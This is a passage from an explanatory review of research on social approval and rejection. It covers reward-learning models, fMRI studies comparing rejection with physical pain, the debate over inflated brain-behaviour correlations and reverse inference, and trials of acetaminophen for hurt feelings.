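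The reward function can't be worked out from the errors alone, because many different reward functions produce the same errors. Suppose a thumbs up is worth 3 to the participant, no feedback 2 and a thumbs down 1, so that even disapproval is mildly pleasant. The expected reward from raters who approve 85% of the time is then 2.7, and a thumbs up from one of them gives an error of 0.3, as before. Adding the same amount to every reward also adds it to the expectation, so it cancels when the expectation is subtracted from the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the errors, but halving the weight w₁ cancels this out in the self-esteem ratings, and the scanner's signal has no absolute scale that would reveal the doubling.

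A more serious difficulty is that the experiments do not show why approval is rewarding. A thumbs up might be rewarding because a person thinks well of the participant, because it suggests that the rater would value a relationship with them, because it raises their rank among the people in the study, or because they have learned to associate approval with future help. In Will's task, a thumbs up is favourable under all four explanations and a thumbs down is unfavourable, so each would produce much the same prediction errors and activity in the striatum.

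The Twitter data show the same problem in practice. When Turner's team replaced likes with retweets as the reward, or added the two together, the models that combined learning with habit still performed best. The result is robust to the choice of reward, so it doesn't show which signal people were responding to.

An error signal also does not show whether approval is a primary reward, because the subtraction works the same way whether the reward's value is learned or innate.

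The learning rule and the self-esteem equation fit in a few lines of code, but they do not specify the reward function. The models give every like the same value, though da Silva Pinho and colleagues note that a like from a friend may count for more than one from a stranger.

Experiments could separate the possible sources of reward while keeping surprise constant. For example, participants could see equally unexpected approval from a rater who wants to meet them, one who admires them but does not want to meet them, and one who pressed the approval button by mistake. If the striatum responded equally to all three, it would be tracking little more than the approval signal itself. If it responded only to the first, relational value would be the better explanation.

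## Brain imaging of rejection and the comparison with physical pain

Learning models represent a thumbs up as a positive reward and a thumbs down as a negative one. Some researchers think rejection also sets off an alarm system that first evolved for physical injury. Tchalova and Eisenberger (2016) use "social pain" for the emotional response to any event that threatens or damages a person's sense of connection to others. They argue that social pain shares some brain regions and chemistry with physical pain.

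### Why evolution might have reused pain

Macdonald and Leary (2005), in *Why does social exclusion hurt?*, argue that a social animal that loses its group needs a signal that interrupts its behavior and is unpleasant enough to make it act. In their account, physical pain already did this for injuries, and because evolution usually adapts existing parts, linking separation to the pain system may have been easier than evolving a separate signal. Eisenberger's review *The Neural Bases of Social Pain* adds that human children take a long time to mature, which makes separation from a caregiver especially dangerous.

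Macdonald and Leary collected similarities between social and physical pain. *The Big Hurt*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article covering their work, gives the example of soldiers who are slow to notice a gunshot wound. Similarly, people whose feelings are easily hurt pay little attention to physical pain while others are leaving them out of a game. People with more social support also tend to have less chronic pain and less pain after operations.

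Fear would explain much of this too. A frightened child also stops what it is doing and runs to its mother, and severe stress of many kinds can dull pain. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect an unpleasant alarm for rejection, but little reason to think that the alarm evolved from pain in particular. Small children could even learn the link, if they are more often hungry, cold or hurt when alone.

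### Same word, same region, same neural code

"Rejection hurts" can be a claim about words, brain regions or neurons, and evidence for one of these claims provides little support for the others.

The claim that people describe rejection in the language of physical pain is the easiest to support. *Does Rejection Hurt?* (Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams, 2003) points out that many languages use words for physical pain to describe separation from other people. But sharing a word doesn't show that two experiences feel alike, since people also call a remark cold without feeling cold. People distressed by a rejection also mostly choose other words. In *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (Woo, Koban and colleagues, 2014), people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up were asked what they had been thinking as they looked at a photograph of their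 former partner. Only 23% of them used any word for pain. Such words made up about 10% of all the negative emotion words, compared with 40% for sadness and 23% for anger.

The claim about regions is that rejection and physical pain raise activity in the same part of the brain. Brain imaging can test this directly, but a region contains a huge number of neurons that do different jobs. The much stronger claim about the neural code is that the same neurons, firing in the same pattern, represent the distress of both a burn and a rejection. Most early imaging studies tested the claim about regions, but readers often took them to support the claim about the neural code.

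### The first scans of exclusion

Eisenberger's team looked at the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex partly because earlier scans had linked activity there to how distressing a pain is, rather than where it is or how hot it feels. Animal research had also linked the cingulate to behavior that keeps animals together. After damage to it, hamster mothers were worse at keeping their pups near, and squirrel monkeys stopped making the cry that reunites them with their group.

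According to Scientific American, the participants were 13 college students. They played the ball-tossing game Cyberball and believed that the other two players were also lying in scanners. Each participant had three scans, always in the same order. In the first, they only watched, because the experimenters told them a technical fault was keeping them out of the game. In the second, they played. In the third, they received seven throws and then none of the next 45 or so. Afterwards they rated how distressed they had felt during the third scan.

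The dorsal anterior cingulate was more active during exclusion than during inclusion, and people with a larger increase reported more distress (r = 0.88). The study had 13 participants, so the 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about 0.64 to 0.96. The true correlation is probably lower than this range suggests, because the researchers reported it at the locations where they had found one. The strongest correlation was about 13 mm from the spot where exclusion raised activity most.

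By contrast, people with more activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex reported less distress (r = −0.68). The team suggested that this area reduces the response in the cingulate. That is plausible, but a correlation in a dozen or so people can't show which region affects the other.

The researchers compared their results with earlier studies of physical pain, rather than inflicting pain themselves, and concluded that exclusion and physical pain share a common anatomical basis. But if the cingulate responds to many things besides pain, its activity during exclusion doesn't show that exclusion is painful.

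The watching scan gives good reason to suspect this. The cingulate was also more active when participants watched the game than when they played, although they had just heard that a technical fault was keeping them out. Eisenberger's team took this to mean that the mere appearance of exclusion triggers the alarm, much as Williams's account of ostracism would predict. But nobody asked participants how they felt during that scan. They might have been frustrated, or still adjusting to the scanner, since the watching scan always came first.

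### Rejection or surprise?

An excluded player also gets fewer throws than expected, so the scans could have picked up surprise instead of hurt. Eisenberger's team considered a related objection, that the cingulate was responding to attention, and thought this unlikely because cingulate activity correlated with distress. That correlation is weaker evidence against surprise, because the players who most expected the ball may have been both the most surprised and the most upset.

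In 2006, Leah Somerville, Todd Heatherton and William Kelley separated the effect of rejection from that of surprise. Their participants judged people from photographs and then saw whether each person had supposedly liked or disliked them. Either kind of feedback could match what the participant expected or contradict it. The dorsal part of the anterior cingulate responded when feedback contradicted expectations, whether the participant was liked or disliked. The ventral part, lower down and further forward, was more active when the participant was liked than when they were disliked, a result that *The neural sociometer* (2011) also cites.

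This design is better than comparing a game with no game, but being disliked by a stranger in a photograph is a mild rejection, and someone who expects it may hardly mind. The dorsal cingulate could still respond to rejections that really hurt.

Whether the dorsal cingulate responds to rejection or to surprise matters for sociometer theory. *The neural sociometer* started from the hypothesis that, when others appraise people, those with more activity in the dorsal cingulate and anterior insula have lower state self-esteem. But if the dorsal cingulate mostly responds to surprise, a link with self-esteem would not show that it tracks rejection. In the model that Will and colleagues fitted, surprising feedback changes self-esteem the most, so surprise alone could produce a link.

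### Former partners and painful heat

In *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011), Ethan Kross and his colleagues tried to evoke a much stronger feeling of rejection and compare it with physical pain in the same people. According to NEJM Clinician, they recruited 40 people who felt "intensely rejected" after an unwanted break-up. In some trials, participants looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about the rejection, or looked at one of a friend and thought about something pleasant. In others, they felt either painful heat or mild warmth on the forearm. They rated the painful heat and the rejection as about equally distressing.

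Rejection and physical pain both activated regions that earlier research had linked to the unpleasantness of pain. More surprisingly, both also activated the secondary somatosensory cortex and the dorsal posterior insula, which help to register the physical sensation itself. Kross's team then checked these locations against more than 500 published imaging studies. At some locations, up to 88% of the studies that reported activity were studies of pain.

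The 88% figure depends on which studies are in the database, so it is not the probability that a participant looking at a photograph was in pain. Suppose a location is active in 60% of pain studies and 10% of all others. If half the studies in the database are about pain, then 86% of the studies reporting activity there will be pain studies. If only a tenth are about pain, that share drops to 40%.

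The photographs also differed in ways other than rejection. A photograph of a former partner can bring back longing and anger, while the friend's photograph was paired with a happy memory. A fairer control would be an equally upsetting memory in which nobody rejected the participant, such as the death of a grandparent.

### Does the cingulate finding survive?

Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021), in *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network*, pooled 53 Cyberball studies with 1,817 participants. They found six clusters of peak activity during exclusion, but none in the dorsal anterior cingulate, even with a more lenient threshold. They also found none there in the 29 studies that used the original sequence of inclusion followed by exclusion, or in the 20 studies whose participants reported more distress after being excluded.

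Earlier meta-analyses from 2013 and 2017 found no reliable activity in the dorsal cingulate. One from 2015 did, but it covered only the anterior cingulate. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng suspect that the fame of the 2003 result led researchers to look there first, and sometimes to mislabel other regions as the dorsal cingulate. Fourteen of the 53 studies reported a peak in the "dorsal anterior cingulate", but six of those peaks had coordinates outside it. Four more studies had peaks inside the region but used a different label. By coordinates alone, then, 12 of the 53 studies (about 23%) had a peak in the region. The abstract says under 15%, which seems to leave out the four studies with different labels.

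The dorsal cingulate may sometimes respond to exclusion even though no cluster appeared there. The studies averaged about 34 participants, and a whole-brain search with a strict threshold can easily miss a small effect in a sample of that size. However, the original study reported a large effect in 13 people, and an effect that large should have appeared regularly in later work.

Recent individual studies are consistent with this. In *Neural signatures of bullying experience and social rejection in teenagers* (2021), exclusion raised activity most in the ventral parts of the anterior cingulate. *Here Comes Revenge* (2024) compared not receiving the ball during exclusion with receiving it during inclusion. Not receiving it raised activity in two regions that do not suggest pain: the occipital lobe, which handles vision, and the paracentral lobule, which deals with movement and touch.

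The ventral cingulate is the better-supported site of the brain's response to exclusion in Cyberball, but its activity is a poor marker of hurt. Somerville's group found more activity there when people were liked, and Will and colleagues found that activity in part of it tracked how much better than expected the feedback was. Because the region responds to both acceptance and exclusion, it may be involved in working out what other people think.

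Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng favour a similar interpretation. The ventral cluster tends to be active together with the default network, a set of regions that people use when they think about themselves, their past and other people's thoughts. An excluded player may be wondering why the others are leaving them out. This interpretation also infers what people are thinking from where their brains are active. The psychological term in a large database that best matched their map was "social", with a correlation of only 0.18.

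One of their clusters, in the right posterior insula, is more favourable to the pain hypothesis. Exclusion reliably activated this region, which is near one of the areas where Kross's team had found that responses to rejection and painful heat overlapped. But the cluster came from the studies that alternated between inclusion and exclusion, not from those using the original design. The posterior insula also processes many kinds of information from the body and senses.

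This meta-analysis covers only Cyberball. The 2015 meta-analysis found more activity in the dorsal cingulate with other rejection tasks, and photographs of former partners also raise it. So dorsal cingulate activity has not proved to be a reliable response to a few minutes of exclusion by strangers, though the region may respond to rejection by someone the participant loved.

### Training a program on heat and testing it on rejection

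Like Wake and Izuma in their study of praise and money, Woo's team looked at the pattern of activity across voxels instead of a region's average. Suppose a region has just two voxels, with these levels of activity:

| Condition | Voxel A | Voxel B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mild warmth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Former partner | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Friend | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Heat and rejection each double average activity, so an ordinary analysis would show an overlap. But the patterns are quite different, because heat affects only voxel A and rejection affects only voxel B.

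A pattern classifier is a program that learns to use such differences. In outline, Woo's team proceeded as follows:

1. They made a brain map for each participant and condition, showing how strongly each voxel responded.
2. They gave the program the maps of everyone except one participant, labelled by condition.
3. The program assigned a weight to each voxel. It multiplied each voxel's activity by its weight and added up the results to get a score, choosing the weights that best separated painful heat from the other conditions.
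4. They gave it two maps from the participant they had left out, one of heat and one of warmth, and it picked the one with the higher score as the painful one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.
5. They gave the same program that participant's maps for the former partner and the friend, without any further training.
6. They repeated this with each participant left out in turn, and then did it all again with a program trained to recognise rejection.

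In the two-voxel example, a program trained on heat and warmth would give voxel A all the weight. The former partner and the friend would then both score 1, so the program could distinguish them only at chance level. If rejection also raised voxel A, the program would detect it without having been trained on any examples of it.

The sample was 60 people, including the 40 from Kross's study, and this analysis used data from 59 of them. The table shows how often each program was right.

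| Program trained to recognise | Heat or warmth | Former partner or friend | Heat or former partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat | 92% | 59% | 100% |
| Rejection | 59% | 80% | 88% |

Each program could identify the experience it was trained on but did little better than chance on the other. Woo and colleagues concluded that pain and rejection have separate representations. They also rejected the idea that both programs were merely detecting something striking or unpleasant, because each would then have worked on both experiences.

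However, the training method partly produced this result. The program for heat was trained to separate heat from all the other conditions, including the former partner, which made it less likely to use any signal that heat and rejection share. The researchers did this deliberately because they wanted patterns specific to each experience, but it makes the two scores of 59% less informative.

They therefore also trained programs on activity in small spheres of brain tissue, this time comparing heat only with warmth and the former partner only with the friend. These programs could use a signal shared by both experiences. In the dorsal cingulate and the anterior insula, programs could identify each experience when trained on it, but those trained on one could not reliably identify the other. Programs trained on one could identify the other in several places outside the main pain regions, including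 the striatum and the right temporoparietal junction.

"Did not transfer reliably" includes a wide range of accuracies. The team counted a program as successful only if it was right roughly 70% of the time, so a region where it was right 62% of the time would count as having separate patterns. The team also reports transfer accuracies of 50% and 51% within the dorsal cingulate. These are weaker evidence than they look, because the team chose those voxels on the basis of an earlier search showing that their patterns did not transfer.

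A simpler test is more convincing. In regions that responded to both heat and rejection, the team checked whether the voxels that responded most to one also responded most to the other. They found no significant correlation between the two responses in the dorsal cingulate, the anterior insula or the two sensory regions from the 2011 paper.

A larger sample showed a slight resemblance between brain responses to physical pain and to rejection. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (2020) compared 165 people's brain responses to painful stimulation with several known patterns. The responses matched a pattern for physical pain at r = 0.074 and a pattern for social rejection at r = 0.017. The match with rejection was weak, but too consistent across people to be chance. The responses matched a pattern for unpleasant pictures even more weakly,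 so some of what pain and rejection share may be common to unpleasant experiences in general.

Each voxel contains many neurons, so a difference between patterns is more informative than a similarity. A reliable difference means that some of the underlying activity differs, but some may still be shared. Heat on the arm and a photograph of a former partner set off very different sensations and thoughts, and the activity associated with these could mask a small group of neurons that signals distress in both cases.

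Kross co-authored Woo's paper, which explicitly revises the 2011 interpretation. The team attributes the change to the finer analysis, not to the 20 additional participants. They still allow that pain and rejection can influence each other and that both involve the brain's own opioids. They think a general response to stress could explain this shared chemistry and the reports that painkillers ease hurt feelings.

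## Statistical and logical faults in the imaging studies

In the first Cyberball scans, cingulate activity correlated with distress at 0.88 among 13 people. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) used this as its first example of a correlation that looked too high. The paper, which had circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", started a long debate about how meaningful such correlations are.

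### How high can a correlation be?

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Psychologists express this using reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well a measure agrees with itself when they repeat it on the same people:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul's team thought that questionnaires on emotion and personality rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and that the signal from a voxel rarely has one above 0.7. On those figures, even if the true correlation were perfect, the expected measured correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. A perfect correlation is also hard to believe, since activity in one small area would have to account for all the differences in how upset people got.

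This ceiling is an average, so a single study can exceed it by luck. Vul and colleagues admitted in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009) that they had been too casual in calling higher values impossible. In a study of 13 people with an expected correlation of 0.75, the observed correlation would be 0.88 or more about one time in ten. If the true correlation were a more believable 0.5, the expected correlation would be 0.37, and a result that high would turn up about once in a thousand tests, but researchers can run thousands of tests on a brain scan.

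### Choosing voxels by the result

In a circular analysis, researchers choose brain locations because activity there correlates with a measure, and then report that correlation. For example, they might correlate distress with activity in every voxel, keep the voxels that pass a threshold, and report their average or highest correlation.

Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments to show the effect of selecting voxels by their correlation with behaviour. Each had 10 people, 10,000 voxels and one behavioural score per person, and every value was random, so the true correlation was zero everywhere. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with the scores at p < .01. Dozens of voxels pass this test by chance. With 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, so the procedure can't produce a low correlation.

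Averaging the chosen voxels makes the problem worse. Much of their noise cancels out, but the chance correlation with the scores remains because every voxel was chosen for it. The average therefore follows the scores more closely than most of the single voxels do, and a graph of it appears to show a strong, tidy relationship.

The same faulty method can produce a strong correlation between the weather and the stock market. Vul's team compared temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 financial instruments over 10 trading days. They averaged only the strongest correlations and got −0.87.

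Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the region without looking at the behavioural scores, for example from an anatomical map. They can also choose voxels using half of the scanning runs and measure the correlation in the other half. A stricter version splits the participants instead of the runs. *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, a preregistered study, shows why splitting the participants is useful. Social ideology correlated with anterior cingulate volume in the first half of the sample, but the second half did not confirm the correlation.

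### How the social-pain studies fared

Vul's team found 55 papers that correlated brain activity with personality, emotion or similar traits, and asked the researchers how they had calculated the correlations. The team got details for 53 papers, and 28 of these used a circular analysis. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from such analyses.

The 2003 Cyberball paper was one of the 28. It may also have reported correlations where there were none. Eisenberger's team accepted a result if at least 10 neighbouring voxels each reached p < .005, and claimed that this kept the false-positive rate for a voxel below one in a million. Vul and colleagues simulated scans of the same size containing only noise, and nearly all of them produced a cluster that passed. Even if the brain filled only a tenth of the scanned volume, 60% of the scans would have produced one. Vul's team suspected that Eisenberger's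 team had taken their rate from a table meant for single flat slices with much less blurring.

That is a serious mistake, but it is less damaging when the researchers chose the region beforehand, because a false cluster will usually appear elsewhere in the brain. The correlation in the cingulate may well be above zero, but nobody can work out its size from the published 0.88.

Vul's team judged that a 2007 study of rejection sensitivity by Kross and others used an independent analysis, and recommended its method of choosing brain regions.

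### The defence of the correlations

Lieberman, one of the researchers on the 2003 paper, replied with Berkman and Wager in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that the analysis has only one inferential step, in which researchers search the brain for correlations that pass a threshold adjusted for the thousands of tests. In their view, the correlation that researchers then report only describes what the search found. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, also thought Vul's team had overstated its case and wrongly cast suspicion on sound methods.

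This is a good defence of the claim that a correlation exists, provided the threshold is right, and Vul's team accepted this. It doesn't justify the reported size of the correlation, which researchers did interpret. In a 2005 paper, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute wrote that cingulate activity explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, against 16% for a questionnaire. The comparison was unfair because only the 74% came from a circular analysis.

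Lieberman's group also ran a simulation in which noise alone rarely produced large correlations in samples of 18 people, the average size in the survey. But the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16. At any one voxel, noise is about 25 times as likely to produce a correlation of 0.8 with 12 people as with 18.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the circular analyses had inflated the correlations. Lieberman's group compared the average circular correlation with the average independent one and put the bias at about 0.12, which they called modest. Vul's team replied that the bias depends on each study's noise, sample and threshold, so it can only be measured by reanalysing the data. They knew of one such reanalysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%. That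 drop in the correlation was about twice Lieberman's estimate, though one case can't show what is typical.

Lieberman also complained, in remarks quoted by The Psychologist, that the circulated version of the paper had left out around 50 correlations, most of which went against its argument. Vul's team later added them, except for 35 from a single paper that they considered irrelevant. The count of 66 out of 78 includes those 35.

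### Are small samples the deeper fault?

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples more than circular analysis. He imagined a study of 20 people that tests 10 regions chosen in advance, each with a true correlation of 0.4. To allow for 10 tests, the researchers require p < .005, which with 20 people means a correlation above about 0.6. Each region has a 13% chance of passing this threshold. In his simulations, the regions that passed had an average correlation of 0.69, even without circular analysis.

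The same threshold makes brain activity look more localised than it is. If a trait correlates weakly with activity across half the brain, a small study will detect one or two spots and miss the rest, and a reader may conclude that the trait depends on those spots. More recent work on anxiety and similar traits is consistent with such widespread correlations. *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits* tested a predictive model on people it hadn't been trained on, and removing any single brain region or network barely changed the model's accuracy.

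Yarkoni gives an example of a correlation that shrank when researchers enlarged the sample. A study of 14 people found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and cingulate activity during a memory task. A follow-up with 53 people found a correlation of −0.28. Yarkoni knew of no functional MRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8.

Vul's team replied that small samples and circular analysis together bias the results, which seems right. A small sample gives a noisy estimate, about as likely to be too low as too high. Such estimates become misleading when researchers report only those that pass a threshold, and a circular analysis makes this selection thousands of times within one study. Choosing the region in advance therefore removes only part of the bias.

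### From dozens of participants to thousands

In 2022, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues strengthened the case for large samples with *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. They correlated brain measures with traits such as cognitive ability and mental health, using scans of about 50,000 people from three large projects. The typical correlation was about 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. A single test needs about 300 people to detect a correlation of 0.16 four times out of five, and about 3,100 to detect one of 0.05. Testing thousands of brain locations requires more people.

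Most of these measures described brain anatomy or activity at rest, so correlations with brain responses to praise or rejection could be larger. Some studies of social tasks suggest they are still small. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* found correlations of 0.20 to 0.28 between activity in regions chosen in advance and scores on a few questionnaires and tests. Many of its other comparisons found no correlation, so these figures may be somewhat inflated.

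Critics of Marek's conclusion argued that the sample size needed depends on the size of the effect, the method of analysis and what the result is for. Programs that combine many voxels can do better than measures from single locations, and some trained on as few as 20 people give highly reliable scores. Reliability helps, but a reliable score need not predict anything else, such as how someone takes criticism.

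Task imaging is also less reliable than Vul's team assumed. Its average reliability was about 0.4 instead of 0.7 in a 2020 meta-analysis of 90 experiments. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, the highest correlation to expect drops from 0.75 to about 0.57.

A task with low reliability of this kind can still locate a real average response, even though it is poor for comparing people. If praise raises activity in the striatum by almost the same amount in everyone, experimenters will find the rise in sample after sample, but they won't be able to tell whose is largest, because the differences between people are smaller than the noise.

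Yarkoni calculated that a study of 20 people with a threshold of p < .001 has about a 40% chance of detecting a large difference between two conditions (d = 0.8), but only a 2.6% chance of detecting a correlation of roughly equivalent size.

### Reading a mental state from a brain region

Larger samples would not fix a different fault, which is logical. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, describes an "epidemic" of reverse inference, in which researchers conclude that a mental process occurred because a brain region was active. An experimenter who scans people in pain and finds activity in a region has learned how likely the activity is, given pain. To infer pain from the activity, one needs the reverse probability, which Bayes' rule gives:

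P(pain | activity) = P(activity | pain) × P(pain) / P(activity)

P(pain) is the prior, or how likely pain seemed before the scan. P(activity) is the overall probability of seeing the activity, whether or not the person is in pain.

Suppose researchers scan 100 people, 20 of whom are in pain. A region is active in 80% of the people in pain and in 40% of the others, so it is active in 16 people with pain and 32 without. If all you know about someone is that the region is active, the probability that they are in pain is 16 out of 48, or 33%. That is higher than the 20% before the scan, but the person is still probably not in pain. If the region were active in only 5% of the others, the probability would be 80%.

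The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the region is active with the process than without it. This ratio is called the Bayes factor, and it is 2 in the first version of the example and 16 in the second. Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to estimate it for Broca's area, whose association with language is one of the best-known links between a region and a function. The area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8% of the others. That gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence by a common convention. Activity in the area would raise the probability that language was involved from 50% to 69%.

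### Does cingulate activity mean pain?

Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, tried to answer this by estimating the right probability, which is how likely various mental processes are given activity in the region. They pointed out that rival claims rested instead on forward inference, from a task to the activity it produces. Using Neurosynth, an automated database of more than 10,000 imaging studies, they concluded that pain described the region's function better than executive control, conflict monitoring or the detection of anything striking.

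Yarkoni, who had developed Neurosynth, argued in a post called *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* that nothing in the database supported the paper's main conclusions. Lieberman and Eisenberger responded in detail on Lieberman's blog, and Yarkoni replied in *Still not selective* (2015).

Wager, who had defended social neuroscience alongside Lieberman in 2009, was among the critics. The critics put the figure for pain at about 12%, about the same as for language, emotion, attention and memory. They also objected to looking for a single best description of a region whose roughly 550 million neurons take part in many processes.

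Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Wager et al*, called for "fair priors", and the choice of prior matters a great deal, as it did for the 88% that Kross's team reported. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that activity in the region is three times as likely with pain as without it. If 4% of the studies in a database are about pain, the probability of pain given activity is 11%. With a prior of 50%, it is 75%. The evidence from the region is the same in both cases, so neither percentage alone shows how selective the region is. That threefold ratio, a Bayes factor of 3, would make the region informative about pain, but "selective" suggests a much stronger link.

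Neither prior is obviously right for an excluded Cyberball player. The inference requires the probability that exclusion causes something like physical pain, which the scans were meant to determine. It also requires the cingulate to be active during exclusion, and the later meta-analysis of 53 Cyberball studies found no reliable activity there. If exclusion doesn't activate the cingulate, the scans can't support the claim, even if that region responds only to pain.

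### Does striatal activity mean reward?

Two of Poldrack's examples of reverse inference come from research on the striatum. In one study, people punished a partner who had cheated them, and the researchers inferred from activity in the striatum that punishing was rewarding. In the other, the striatum of mother rats responded more to suckling pups than to cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Both conclusions could be true, but the striatum also responds to things other than reward. In studies of social media feedback, it was active after both positive and negative feedback.

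The inference is safer for praise, because there is other evidence that people like it. Izuma's participants read words that a separate group had rated as desirable, so they probably enjoyed the best ones. Experiments with children and with social media users also show that people work for approval. The scans therefore add little to the case that praise is rewarding, though they help show where the brain responds to it.

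Reverse inference is riskier when nobody knows whether the event was pleasant. For example, when the mere presence of observers changes the striatum's response to a gamble, the participants may be looking forward to approval, or they may just be more alert.

Bayes' rule also applies to whether approval is innately rewarding. If a striatal response to approval is about as likely when the value of approval is learned as when it is innate, the Bayes factor is close to 1, and the response is little evidence for either view.

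### Which findings about approval are exposed?

The table shows how much each problem affects some of the main imaging results. "Compares people" means that the result depends on which people have stronger responses or larger brain regions. Small samples and low reliability weaken these results the most.

| Finding | Circular choice of location | Compares people | Needs reverse inference |
|---|---|---|---|
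| Cingulate activity and distress correlate at 0.88 (Eisenberger and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | To call the distress pain |
| Praise and money activate the same parts of the striatum (Izuma and colleagues) | Not for the overlap itself | No | Only to show that praise is rewarding |
| A program trained on money recognises praise (Wake and Izuma) | Partly, because the region came from the same scans | No | No |
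| Prediction errors correlate with striatal activity at a spot from an earlier study (Will and colleagues, 2020) | No | No | No |
| Programs for heat and rejection do not transfer (Woo and colleagues) | Only for the follow-up test inside the cingulate | No | No |
| Learning from likes is linked to brain volumes (da Silva Pinho and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes | No |

The result from Will's second study holds up best, because the researchers chose the brain location using one group of people and tested it in another. The insula result that failed to replicate in the same study came from comparing people with one another.

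The link between the nucleus accumbens and social media use also comes from comparing people with one another, as does the finding that people who prefer friendly relationships respond more to social rewards. The second finding came from only 20 participants. By Yarkoni's figures, a study of that size has a 61% chance of detecting a true correlation as large as 0.5, even with a single test at p < .05. If the true correlation is smaller, as Marek's results suggest it usually is, studies this small will mostly miss it and will overestimate it when they do detect it.

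## Drug studies of hurt feelings and social connection

Heat and rejection produce mostly different patterns in brain scans, but the scans could miss a small group of neurons that responds to both. Drugs offer another test. If rejection hurts partly because it uses the same mechanisms as physical pain, a painkiller that acts on those mechanisms should dull hurt feelings too.

Inferring a shared mechanism from a drug's effects is riskier than predicting a drug's effects from a shared mechanism, because one drug can relieve two kinds of distress that have different mechanisms. A strong sleeping pill, for example, relieves both toothache and homesickness by putting the person to sleep.

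Most of the experiments use acetaminophen (paracetamol), sold as Tylenol in the United States. Most researchers accept that it relieves pain by acting on the central nervous system rather than at the injury, but they don't know exactly how. Possible mechanisms include effects on serotonin and on the body's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals.

### Three weeks of acetaminophen

*Acetaminophen Reduces Social Pain* (DeWall, MacDonald and colleagues, 2010) reported two experiments. In the first, 62 students took one pill on waking and another before bed for three weeks. Thirty got 1,000 mg of acetaminophen a day and the other 32 got a placebo. Every evening, the students rated how much things like teasing had hurt their feelings that day.

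Hurt feelings declined slightly in the acetaminophen group, by 0.0081 points a day (p < 0.05), and did not change significantly in the placebo group. By day 21, the acetaminophen group scored 0.38 points lower than the placebo group, a fairly large difference (d = −0.76). But it had already scored 0.14 points lower on day 1, though that difference was not significant. The fairest test compares the two groups' rates of change, which differed only marginally significantly (d = −0.43, p ≤ 0.10).

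The slow decline is also odd for a drug with a half-life of about four hours. DeWall and colleagues doubt that the drug built up in the body. They suggest that people who feel less hurt may also find it easier to rethink a rejection, which could make the benefit grow. That might be right, but the experiment did not test it.

In the second experiment, 25 students took either 2,000 mg of acetaminophen or a placebo every day for three weeks and then played Cyberball in a scanner. The team doubled the dose to compensate for the smaller sample. The ten students on acetaminophen had a smaller response to exclusion than the 15 on placebo in the dorsal anterior cingulate (d = 0.89) and the anterior insula (d = 0.96). The researchers chose both regions in advance from anatomy, so the analysis was not circular. Because the sample was so small, the 95% interval for the cingulate effect is wide, from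 about 0.05 to 1.7.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how distressed they said they felt (p = 0.24). This is a problem because the scans were meant to explain why the drug makes people feel less hurt. Ten people on the drug are too few to rule out a moderate effect on distress. Or there may have been little distress to relieve. Roy Baumeister, one of the co-authors, had argued a year earlier that laboratory rejection mostly leaves people numb.

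### Later studies of acetaminophen and rejection

The later studies changed the dose, the kind of rejection or the measure of hurt, so none is an exact repeat.

| Study | People | Acetaminophen | Main result | Effect in some people or measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeWall and colleagues, diary | 62 | 1,000 mg a day, three weeks | Marginal difference in how hurt feelings changed | Lower hurt feelings from day 9 |
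| DeWall and colleagues, scanner | 25 | 2,000 mg a day, three weeks | Smaller response in cingulate and insula | None on reported distress |
| Kozel (2016) | 125 | One dose | No significant effect on needs or mood after exclusion | Needs, in people who rarely take the drug |
| Slavich and others (2019) | 42 | 1,000 mg a day, three weeks | Effect depended on forgiveness | Hurt feelings fell 18.5% in very forgiving people |
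| Hofman and others (2021) | 72 | One dose of 1,000 mg | No effect on heart or brain response | Predictions of being liked |

In the doctoral dissertation *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Social Pain*, Kozel (2016) investigated why acetaminophen had not changed reported distress in the scanner study. Exclusion in Cyberball strongly threatened participants' needs, such as belonging and control, but acetaminophen did not significantly change this effect (p = 0.20). It did not significantly change positive or negative mood either.

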